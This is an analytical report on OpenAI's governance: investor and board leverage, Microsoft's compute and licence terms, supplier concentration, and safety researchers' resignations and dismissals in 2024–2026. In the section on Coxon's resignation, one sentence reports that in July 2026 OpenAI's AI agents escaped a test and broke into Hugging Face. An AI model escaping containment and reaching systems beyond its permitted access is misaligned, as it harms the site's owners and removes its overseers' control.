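Investors do receive information. On 10 November 2026, president Greg Brockman, finance chief Sarah Friar and a product executive took shareholders' questions about the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Private investors often negotiate further rights, such as a veto over new stock that ranks ahead of theirs. If OpenAI's investors have such agreements, they are not public.

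Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the company's stated purpose. At a private company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, worth $25 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, and Microsoft owns well over that. But a court would normally accept a decision that directors had made on good information and without a personal interest, so a suit is a poor way to get a chief executive reinstated.

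Investors can also influence the board without voting. Two bank CEOs joined the board in July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the custody bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interprets the appointments as preparation for a listing. If that is right, the Foundation, which alone appoints directors, chose them partly to reassure investors.

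### Shareholders' doubts about Altman

The investors who lobbied the board in November 2023 wanted Altman back. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by Mint, that some shareholders had begun to question privately whether he should lead OpenAI through a listing and had suggested Taylor as a possible successor. Taylor responded with a statement calling Altman "uniquely qualified", and the largest investors said they supported Altman.

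According to the article, these shareholders have some reason for concern because Altman's large investments are in other companies. He proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors, at more than six times its previous valuation. Some employees doubted that Helion's technology would work. OpenAI refused to invest but agreed to a deal that gives it the right to buy Helion's electricity. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had worried about the same kind of conflict of interest.

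While SoftBank was negotiating its $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman also asked it to invest in Helion, a fusion company, and it did. SoftBank may have liked Helion, so this doesn't prove that it was paying for better terms. But when many investors want shares in a company, the person who runs it can ask them for favours. By late 2026 OpenAI was chasing investors, so Altman was probably less able to do this.

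It is hard to know how far to trust either side of the April report. The doubters were anonymous and might have been few or held small stakes. The largest investors had good reason to praise Altman whatever they thought of him, because criticising him before a listing could have reduced the value of their shares.

The report makes it less likely that investors would unite behind Altman again. If some of them already prefer Taylor, a board that appointed him could lose less money and support than the directors who had only Emmett Shear to offer. Taylor chairs both boards, so he would first have to recuse himself from a decision that could give him the job.

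These shareholders might be unreliable allies, though, because they were asking who would best run a listed company. A board that dismissed Altman for taking too many risks with safety would want a successor willing to delay products and give up revenue. An investor who had complained about Helion might well object even more to that successor.

### Public shareholders

If OpenAI listed its shares, it would gain investors who could not bargain as Amazon and SoftBank did, because public buyers either accept the price or don't buy. A pension fund with 0.1% of OpenAI could sell within minutes, but selling would hardly affect the company. The fund would also have little reason to pay for a campaign that mostly benefited other shareholders.

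If many shareholders sold at once after a board decision, the share price would visibly fall. OpenAI would lose no cash, but raising more would dilute existing owners further. In the calculation above, its cash burn after 2027 averages $64 billion a year. If it needed to raise that amount by selling new shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation, the buyers would own 4.9% of the enlarged company. After a 30% fall in the price, they would own 6.8%. That extra dilution is unpleasant, but it wouldn't force the directors to reverse their decision.

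A falling share price would sooner affect others who watch it: employees could see their pay shrinking, and lenders might raise their rates. No shareholder would need to threaten anything, and the board would have nobody to negotiate with, whereas in 2023 the directors could at least talk to Thrive and Microsoft.

In most listed companies, a low share price also makes a takeover more likely, because a bidder can buy the shares cheaply and replace the board. At OpenAI, a bidder could buy every share except the Foundation's and still not be able to appoint a director, if the Class N rights survive the listing. Public shareholders would find it easier to sue, however, because the 2% threshold for a listed company becomes 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Almost any fund could meet that.

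Investors' leverage over the board is likely to be greatest just before a listing. OpenAI's bankers will want to show buyers a stable leadership, and Amazon's $35 billion depends on the listing going ahead, unless OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence first. A dismissal at that point could put both the listing proceeds and Amazon's money at risk.

After a listing, the board might need investors much less. On the assumptions above, OpenAI needs about $133 billion more by the end of 2030. Anthropic raised over $100 billion in its listing. If OpenAI matched that and collected Amazon's money, it would have about $135 billion, enough to pay for the whole plan if its forecasts held. It has already missed one forecast by 80%, so the directors would be unwise to assume that they would never need more money from investors.

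## Compute suppliers and Microsoft's changing hold

In November 2023, Microsoft was both OpenAI's largest investor and the only company allowed to supply its computing capacity. It had agreed that January to invest $10 billion. According to *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023), OpenAI had received only a fraction of that amount when the board dismissed Sam Altman, and a significant portion of the investment was to come as cloud computing instead of cash. OpenAI could use that portion only on Microsoft's machines, not to pay for a move to another supplier.

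### What the contract allowed

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, examined the partnership after Altman's return. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives the main terms in force in 2023, with many details deleted at the companies' request:

- OpenAI had to buy a series of dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft.
- It had to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.
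- Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the same rights for itself.
- The licence left out artificial general intelligence (AGI).
- OpenAI had to disclose certain information to Microsoft, but the published text omits what.
- The agreement ran until 2030.

Microsoft had no formal say in who ran OpenAI. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. Microsoft had more control over larger changes. An OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit, lists "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval, including any merger. Microsoft had put in 85% of the money, enough for a veto. If the 2023 agreement kept this term, the directors would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with Anthropic.

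The CMA concluded that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it supplied OpenAI's computing capacity. However, there seems to be no evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off that weekend. The CMA found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with OpenAI's directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other executives.

Cutting off OpenAI's compute would also have been hard to justify, because Microsoft would have broken its contract and a court might then have released OpenAI from the exclusivity. Microsoft could more easily have withheld extra capacity. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, believed that Microsoft was on course to deliver far more capacity than the contract required and could send the surplus to a new team of its own.

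### Why the licence mattered most

Several companies had enough chips to employ OpenAI's researchers, but only Microsoft also had the right to use OpenAI's models. Semafor's *How Satya Nadella won* (2023) argued that this licence and the departing staff would have given Microsoft OpenAI's existing technology and the people to develop what came next. OpenAI could not take its technology to a rival cloud.

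Patel and Nishball estimated how much time the staff would have lost by moving. The last column below applies their estimates to the earlier noncompete example, in which the board's decision and the loss from a walkout were both worth 10. In that example, a year's delay raised the value of the decision after a walkout from 2 to 6.

| Where the staff regroup | Estimated delay | The board can hold out if the chance of a walkout is below |
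|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with OpenAI's models, training data and code | Almost none | 56% |
| Microsoft, with the models but not the data and code | 4–6 months | 61% |
| A new company | More than a year | 71% or more |

On these figures, the choice of Microsoft over a new company left the board 10 to 15 percentage points worse off. The licence explains only part of this difference, because a new company would also have struggled to find chips. The short delay in the second row suggests that the staff's knowledge was worth more than the files. Patel and Nishball wrote on 20 November, when they thought the walkout was already happening, and they did not know whether Microsoft could freely use the training data and code. The CMA's redactions leave that unclear.

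Nadella publicly played down the risk to Microsoft. On the day of the dismissal, Microsoft (2023) announced that it had "full access to everything we need". Soon afterwards, Nadella told New York magazine that customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared. He said Microsoft had all the rights to continue the work, adding, "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything" (quoted in Windows Central, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says OpenAI wouldn't have existed*). He also said of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

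Nadella sounded less confident of Microsoft's self-sufficiency when he testified under oath in May 2026. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and outsourcing much of its core development. He said it couldn't afford two supercomputers, so it had given OpenAI machines that its own AI teams wanted. Courthouse News reports that he explained his earlier phrase "below them, above them" as a reference to the technology, and said Microsoft would still have had a position in it if OpenAI had imploded.

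Nadella had reasons to slant both accounts. In 2023 he was reassuring customers and shareholders, and in 2026 Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose, so it suited Nadella to describe Microsoft as a partner rather than an owner. The least convincing part of the 2023 statement is the claim to have the people, because Microsoft would hardly have considered paying so much for OpenAI's team if it already had them. In a deposition, Nadella confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of taking on the team at about $25 billion, or $32 million for each of 770 employees.

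The directors had one power over Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's website said at the time that the nonprofit's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft had no rights to such a system. The board could therefore have withheld a future model by declaring it AGI, but it could not have taken back GPT-4 without making the same claim about it, which few people would have believed.

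### How the exclusivity ended

The crisis made Microsoft warier too. The Decoder's *Microsoft reconsidered OpenAI investment strategy after Altman's brief ouster*, citing the New York Times, reports that Altman had asked Nadella for billions more in the autumn of 2023, and that Nadella seemed open to it until the dismissal left him "shocked and concerned". It adds that OpenAI then looked for money and computing capacity elsewhere. By late 2024 OpenAI had found a way round the exclusivity. According to a report quoted by the technology writer Siegler, a contract provision let it arrange a data centre in Texas with one of Microsoft's rivals.

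| Date | Where OpenAI could get capacity | Where it could sell its models | Microsoft's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft only, unless it agreed otherwise | Azure only | Exclusive; AGI left out |
| January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | Developers' access (the API) on Azure only | No announced change |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | The API on Azure only, including API products made with third parties; other products on any cloud | Models and products to 2032, including those developed after AGI |
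| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Azure as "primary" partner | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

On 21 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a change that gave it a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply it before turning to anyone else. Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology, its share of revenue and its exclusive hosting of the API until 2030, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft clarifies OpenAI relationship after Stargate megadeal*.

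Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal that October, when OpenAI needed its approval for the recapitalization. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's rights over major decisions covered the conversion into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI had told the CMA a year earlier that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to gain more influence. In the final agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025).

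Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute was worth little to Microsoft by the time it gave that right up, because it didn't want to supply all the compute itself. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) points out that OpenAI wanted far more capacity than Microsoft would have wanted to finance.

The October terms also require an independent panel of experts to verify that OpenAI has reached AGI, so the board can no longer end Microsoft's rights by its own declaration. Even after verification, Microsoft would lose access only to research methods and would keep its licence to models and products. Microsoft (2025) lists model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models among the technology it could still use.

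Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel verifies AGI, its models are subject to a limit on computing power, but that limit is well above what was used to train the leading models of 2025. An OpenAI researcher who moved to Microsoft could therefore do frontier work there with fewer restrictions than in 2023.

The last change, on 27 April 2026, mostly concerned sales. OpenAI (2026) called the amended agreement a simplification. Under the terms published by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030 at the same rate, but now up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. The rate is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and GeekWire cites a report that puts the cap at $38 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the cap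 after $190 billion in revenue.

Amazon benefited most directly from the end of Microsoft's exclusivity. Many large companies buy AI models through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership "limits enterprise reach", according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

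In February, while Microsoft still had exclusive rights to the ordinary API, Amazon and OpenAI agreed that Bedrock would offer a narrower product, an environment for AI agents that remember earlier steps of a task. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business customers. The April amendment let Amazon offer OpenAI's ordinary models on Bedrock too, and Amazon soon began doing so for a limited group of customers.

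These changes did not end the licence. When Microsoft's rights became non-exclusive, OpenAI could let others use its models, but Microsoft could still use them as before. That continued access is what matters for staff considering a walkout.

### The suppliers OpenAI has now

The table shows what OpenAI has agreed to buy from cloud and data centre companies. Capacity is the electrical power the machines use, measured in gigawatts (GW).

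| Supplier | Announced commitment | Share of total | Announced capacity and dates | Known to be in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 41.6% | 4.5 GW; about five years from 2027 | Part of a site in Abilene, Texas, since 2025 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 34.7% | Capacity not disclosed; agreed October 2025 | Large-scale use since before 2023; amount not disclosed |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 19.2% | $38 billion over seven years from November 2025; $100 billion over eight years from 2026, including 2 GW of Amazon's own chips | Some since November 2025 |
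| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | 3.1% | Capacity not disclosed; contracts of March, May and September 2025 | Some; amount not disclosed |
| Cerebras | More than $10 billion | 1.4% | 0.75 GW in stages to 2028 | One small coding model since February 2026 |
| Google | Not disclosed | Not counted | Reported in June 2025 | Some; amount not disclosed |

The commitments in the table add up to about $720 billion. Axios reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had already committed $1.4 trillion, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO* describes that figure as Altman's goal for building 30 GW. The $1.4 trillion included plans for chips that did not yet have a data centre. The table leaves out OpenAI's agreement to use 6 GW of AMD's chips, which its law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes, because those chips will go into data centres that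 a supplier may already be charging for.

The three capacities in the table alone total 7.25 GW, but far less is running. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 GW in 2025, up from 0.2 GW in 2023.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the results. A single supplier gives an index of 1, and five equal suppliers give 0.2. For OpenAI's commitments, the calculation is

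0.416² + 0.347² + 0.192² + 0.031² + 0.014² ≈ 0.33

which is the same as for three equal suppliers. In 2023 the index was 1 or close to it. The missing Google contract makes little difference, since even a $50 billion commitment would lower the index only to 0.29. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18, although they apply that threshold to whole markets and not to one company's suppliers.

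An index of capacity in service would be higher, because Oracle's contract has barely begun. OpenAI has not published a breakdown by supplier. As an invented example, if Microsoft supplied 60% of today's capacity, Oracle 25% and three others 5% each, the index would be 0.43.

The cloud suppliers also share suppliers of their own, chiefly Nvidia. If Nvidia made all the chips behind the Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave contracts and Amazon's first $38 billion, its share would be 85%, and a concentration index by chip maker would be 0.74. The true figure is lower, because Oracle is also installing AMD chips and Microsoft designs some of its own, but OpenAI's chips clearly come from fewer companies than its cloud services do.

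### Whether more suppliers have less leverage

OpenAI can fairly easily spread the work of serving a model to users across suppliers. If Amazon withdrew, OpenAI could send more requests to Azure, though responses would be slower at busy times. But a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips on one fast network, so spare capacity at four other companies is little help unless one of them has enough in one place.

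The times below are rough judgements.

| What OpenAI would need to move a training run | Time lost |
|---|---|
| A free site with the same kind of chips | Several weeks |
| A free site with different chips, for which engineers must adapt the code | Three to six months |
| A new site | A year or more |

A supplier with 20% of OpenAI's capacity could therefore delay the company's next model by months if that share included the main training site. The concentration index does not measure this risk because it counts all capacity as interchangeable. It also relies on suppliers acting independently. If a dismissal made them all doubt OpenAI's future, they might ask for advance payment in the same week, even without speaking to one another.

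However, the largest suppliers would hurt themselves by withdrawing. Microsoft owns about 23% of OpenAI, so a 10% fall from OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion would cost Microsoft about $29 billion, before any lost Azure sales. Amazon is also a shareholder. Oracle can't easily withdraw because it has borrowed to build data centres for OpenAI, whose $300 billion commitment was more than half of the $523 billion in contracted future revenue that Oracle reported in December 2025.

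Such suppliers are more likely to lobby a board than to cut off its company's compute, and Microsoft lobbied OpenAI's board in 2023. Nadella objected to two candidates for the new board, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, over their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that OpenAI could have ignored him. Neither candidate joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later did.

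With five or six suppliers, no single company has that much influence. Amazon and Microsoft compete for the same customers and might want different things from a new chief executive, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's executives had to satisfy only one supplier. Having more suppliers helps the board, mostly in ordinary business. In the first half of 2023, for instance, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and it did not go ahead. Today OpenAI could offer that company its models on another cloud.

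### Contracts that OpenAI has to pay for

OpenAI now relies less on its suppliers' goodwill but owes them more money. About $540 billion falls due between 2026 and 2030, assuming that OpenAI pays Oracle evenly from 2027 to 2031 and Microsoft evenly from 2026 to 2032, and that the other contracts follow their stated terms. That is 63% of the $856 billion OpenAI plans to spend on computing and infrastructure in those years.

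The remaining spending, roughly $315 billion, is larger than the $278 billion shortfall in OpenAI's forecasts. A cautious board could in principle cancel that spending without breaking any of these contracts or needing new investors. But the forecast revenue depends on the extra capacity, and chip orders may already commit some of the money.

The Oracle contract alone would cost $60 billion a year. That is 57% of the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2027, or 86% if revenue only doubles that year instead of tripling. OpenAI presumably pays only as Oracle delivers, so the first year's bill should be smaller. But large cloud contracts often require customers to pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. If OpenAI's contracts do, a board that slowed the company down would reduce its revenue without saving much on computing.

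Microsoft's credits used to reduce the cash OpenAI needed for computing. According to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, the credits covered much of the cost of training models, but OpenAI paid mostly in cash to run them for users. Running them cost $3.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft's 20% share of revenue implied that OpenAI earned at least $2.1 billion that quarter, so the gap may be smaller than $1.5 billion.

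Suppose the Foundation's safety committee halts a model's release for the first six months of 2027, and OpenAI loses a fifth of its expected revenue in that time. At the forecast rate, the loss would be $10.5 billion, which OpenAI could afford with roughly $100 billion in cash at the start of the year. A halt that lasted all year and cost half the revenue would take $52.5 billion, nearly all of the $60 billion that OpenAI would otherwise have left at the end of 2027. The directors could still order it, but they would then need investors, lenders or suppliers willing to wait for payment almost at once.

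This pressure acts more slowly than a walkout and is harder to negotiate away. In 2023 the directors could keep the company running by settling with Altman. A similar deal wouldn't remove OpenAI's monthly compute bill, though the directors might persuade Oracle or Microsoft to defer part of it, since both would lose more if OpenAI defaulted.

The board has exchanged one dependence for another. It would now be in a somewhat stronger position in a short dispute over computing capacity, but it is in a weaker one if it wants the company to grow more slowly, because the chief executive's spending plans are now contracts that bind any successor. Even a successor as cautious as Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed in 2023, would inherit bills that only a fast-growing company could pay.

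OpenAI's many new suppliers do little to protect the board against a walkout. Staff with somewhere else to work can leave even if the suppliers keep serving OpenAI, and until 2032 Microsoft can offer those staff both chips and the models they built. The directors could reduce the other danger more easily, by insisting that new computing contracts let OpenAI postpone deliveries without penalty when the safety committee halts a release.

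## Why departures over safety have moved the company less

Researchers who think OpenAI neglects safety are as free to leave as the staff who threatened to follow Altman, because they work under the same California law and rival labs are just as keen to hire them. Many have left since 2024, but none of these departures made OpenAI reverse a decision within days, as the staff's November 2023 letter did.

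### How the 2023 letter differed

| Feature | The letter of November 2023 | Departures over safety since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 747 of 770 staff by the end of the first day | One person or a few at a time |
| Timing | Before most signatories had left, so the board could still keep them | Usually announced once the person had already decided to go |
| Leader to follow | Altman, with Brockman | None; people went to different places |
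| Ready employer | Microsoft, with jobs for everyone | Separate offers to individuals, some from Anthropic |
| Demand | Altman's return and a new board | Usually none, or a general call for more care |
| Effect on colleagues' equity if it succeeded | Would rescue a share sale | Would probably cost revenue, at least at first |

The staff who signed the letter still worked at OpenAI, so the directors could keep them by giving way. A researcher who resigns and then explains why has given up that bargaining power. Changing course won't bring her back, so her departure gives OpenAI little reason to do it unless others seem likely to follow.

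The staff who threatened to quit were demanding Altman's return, and he was both their leader and much of the reason to join the new employer. He also helped to organise the campaign. Late on Sunday 19 November he suggested to Mira Murati that staff "get a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join", according to the messages in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*. Staff had probably started a letter by then, but it helped that an executive as senior as Murati was ready to support it. Researchers who left over safety do not seem to have had such a senior ally.

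The demand to reinstate Altman was also easy to check, because everyone would know at once whether he was chief executive again. But staff may need a year to find out whether a company meant its promise to take safety more seriously.

Equity encourages employees to join an exit threat that protects the company's value and discourages them from joining one that lowers it. For an employee with $10 million in OpenAI equity, a letter that prevents a 20% fall in the company's value saves $2 million. If she helps stop a model's release and this lowers the company's value by 5%, she loses $500,000. She may well think safety is worth that much, but the organisers need many colleagues who agree. Her equity would instead give her a reason to oppose an unsafe release if she expected it to do the company more damage than a delay, which was reasonable to expect after the security incidents of 2026.

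### What a lab loses when its critics leave one at a time

Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book supplied the terms exit and voice, began by asking why Nigeria's railways performed so badly even though they competed with trucks. He argued that the customers who minded most, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. The railways could survive losing their business, but without their complaints nobody pressed for improvement.

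A lab can lose its critics in the same way. Suppose 60 researchers would resign together over a safety decision, and management would back down if 50 of them threatened to. If 15 leave in the first year for a lab they trust more, the remaining 45 are too few to make management back down. After four years all 60 have gone, and management has never faced a threat large enough to change its decision. Their replacements knew the company's direction when they joined, so they are probably less inclined to object.

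David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned around the start of October 2026. He argued in The Atlantic that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson wrote that after only three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees. That is partly because OpenAI has grown so much. If all 770 people from November 2023 were still there, they would be about a sixth of the staff. But it also means that few people at OpenAI were there when the staff forced the board to change its mind.

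### Departures in 2024 and 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing capacity the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. According to press reports from May 2024, the team never received anything close to that share, and OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

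Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded the startup Safe Superintelligence (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Few safety disputes have involved a demand as precise as 20% of a stock of chips. The team also had respected leaders, but they left for different employers and did not take the company's other researchers with them. They are not publicly known to have threatened to resign together if OpenAI did not deliver the chips.

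John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had taken on more of the alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. He did not criticise OpenAI and, according to Capital Brief, said he was confident that it would "continue to thrive without me". A friendly farewell like this is common and sensible, since a researcher may want to work with former colleagues again, but it puts no pressure on the company.

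These departures may still have had some effect. Eleven days after Leike's criticism, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a model's release. Altman was a member until that September. OpenAI had another reason to set up a committee, because it had just started training its next large model. If the resignations helped bring the committee about, they gave the board a new power, but the researchers still didn't get their chips.

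Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance research, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit papers, expecting to lose vested equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose it showed that he was sincere, but he had nothing more he could threaten to give up.

OpenAI backed down on those exit papers within weeks, after the press published them, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. It was the fastest concession after any of the safety departures, and it made all his colleagues' vested equity more secure. His warning about the company's pace brought no comparable change.

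In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. They argued that OpenAI would betray its mission if the nonprofit gave up control, and that managers had used the nonprofit's role to recruit them. Rosie Campbell, another of the twelve, had signed the 2023 letter to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Less than four weeks after the brief was filed, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

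The former staff got what they had asked for, but Bret Taylor credited civic leaders and the two attorneys general, who could have blocked the restructuring. Their brief probably mattered as evidence for people with legal power. Former employees can give such evidence more safely than current ones, but they depend on an official or a judge to act on it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

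Jacob Coxon, who had earlier left OpenAI for Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He warned that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His message had more than 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely.

NDTV reported that month that Coxon left before his equity vested. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, he had pledged by November to donate his equity, which may mean what he still held from OpenAI. Either way, he left two months before Anthropic's listing made its shares easy to sell.

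Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The timing suggests that the resignation may have played a part, but it was only one of several pressures. The public had been worried since July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic has not attributed any change to Coxon's resignation.

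Coxon did not ask his colleagues to follow him, and there was no obvious place for them to go. Anthropic is a natural destination for a researcher who thinks OpenAI is careless, but one who thinks every leading lab is moving too fast would have to leave the field. Resigning then means giving up most of her career, and her lab can expect few people to imitate her.

### The dismissals of October 2026

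OpenAI dismissed three safety staff on 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Mikita Balesni was working with other labs on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

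A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise about outside evaluators, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI gave its own account the next day, and the two sides disagree about nearly every point that either has made public.

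| Subject | OpenAI's account | The three researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | They broke clear rules on sensitive information; it had nothing to do with raising safety concerns | They followed the norms of the time; Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety first |
| Leaked details of the Astra model | Suspected them of passing design details to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly in disappearing messages | They did not leak to the press, and the resulting article hurt their own work |
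| Contact with METR | Has not publicly linked the dismissals to it | Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that this was the reason, and that talking to METR was his job |
| An executive's email | Has given no public details | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Anything further | A "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter covers | Rumours mention a board-level memo, which OpenAI never raised with them |

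ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints OpenAI's public statement in full. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting of the suspicion about Greenblatt and adds that the security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) gives Korbak's version of what OpenAI told him.

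Neither account is complete enough to settle the matter. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private. The blogger Zvi concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a company with a sound reason might have legal or ethical grounds for withholding it, but a company with a poor reason would also benefit from staying silent. The researchers can describe what they did and what OpenAI told them, but they can't answer an accusation that nobody has put to them.

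Three people who spoke to an outside evaluator lost their jobs. Whatever the reason, their colleagues now know this when deciding whether to do the same. OpenAI says it welcomes criticism and forgives honest mistakes, but unless it also publishes clear rules, cautious employees will probably say less.

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang urged colleagues to "take a stand". The letter ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff had posted in support of Altman in 2023. Staff do not seem to have answered with a public letter of their own, though in 2023 they took three days to sign one supporting Altman, whose dismissal the board had barely explained.

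One difference is that in 2023 the board's decision threatened everyone's equity, while the loss of three people from a staff of about 4,500 did not noticeably affect the share price. The three also were not asking for their jobs back. Their recommendations were so moderate that OpenAI could say it agreed with them, so their colleagues had no open refusal to protest.

An early test of the first recommendation came on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four outside groups will see some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, including unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

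Outside assessors have real access to OpenAI, but much less than an employee has. Apollo will have six people there for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, explains that Apollo can publish what staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will examine one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

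Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms Apollo published support the objection. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics.

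Balesni said that in his last week he asked colleagues why the evaluators were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. The promise had been public and fairly specific, but the dismissals removed three employees who were likely to keep asking about it.

### The super PAC

Staff had more success in 2026 when they objected to personal political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It opposed candidates who favoured strict AI laws. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

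OpenAI employees saw this as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Some warned that OpenAI would lose people to Anthropic over it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May to explain the company's connection to the group.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a blog post saying that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only on 30 September, from the New York Times.

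As the title of Lovely's article suggests, the staff may have forced Brockman to back down. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that some of the staff support, also credits pressure from inside and outside the company. But a person close to the decision says that Brockman had doubts of his own, and in May he said publicly that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The second donation was due in the first three months of the year, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, so it was already late when staff confronted Lehane. Brockman may have been hesitating before then, perhaps because of earlier complaints from staff, and the meeting in May may have led him to back out.

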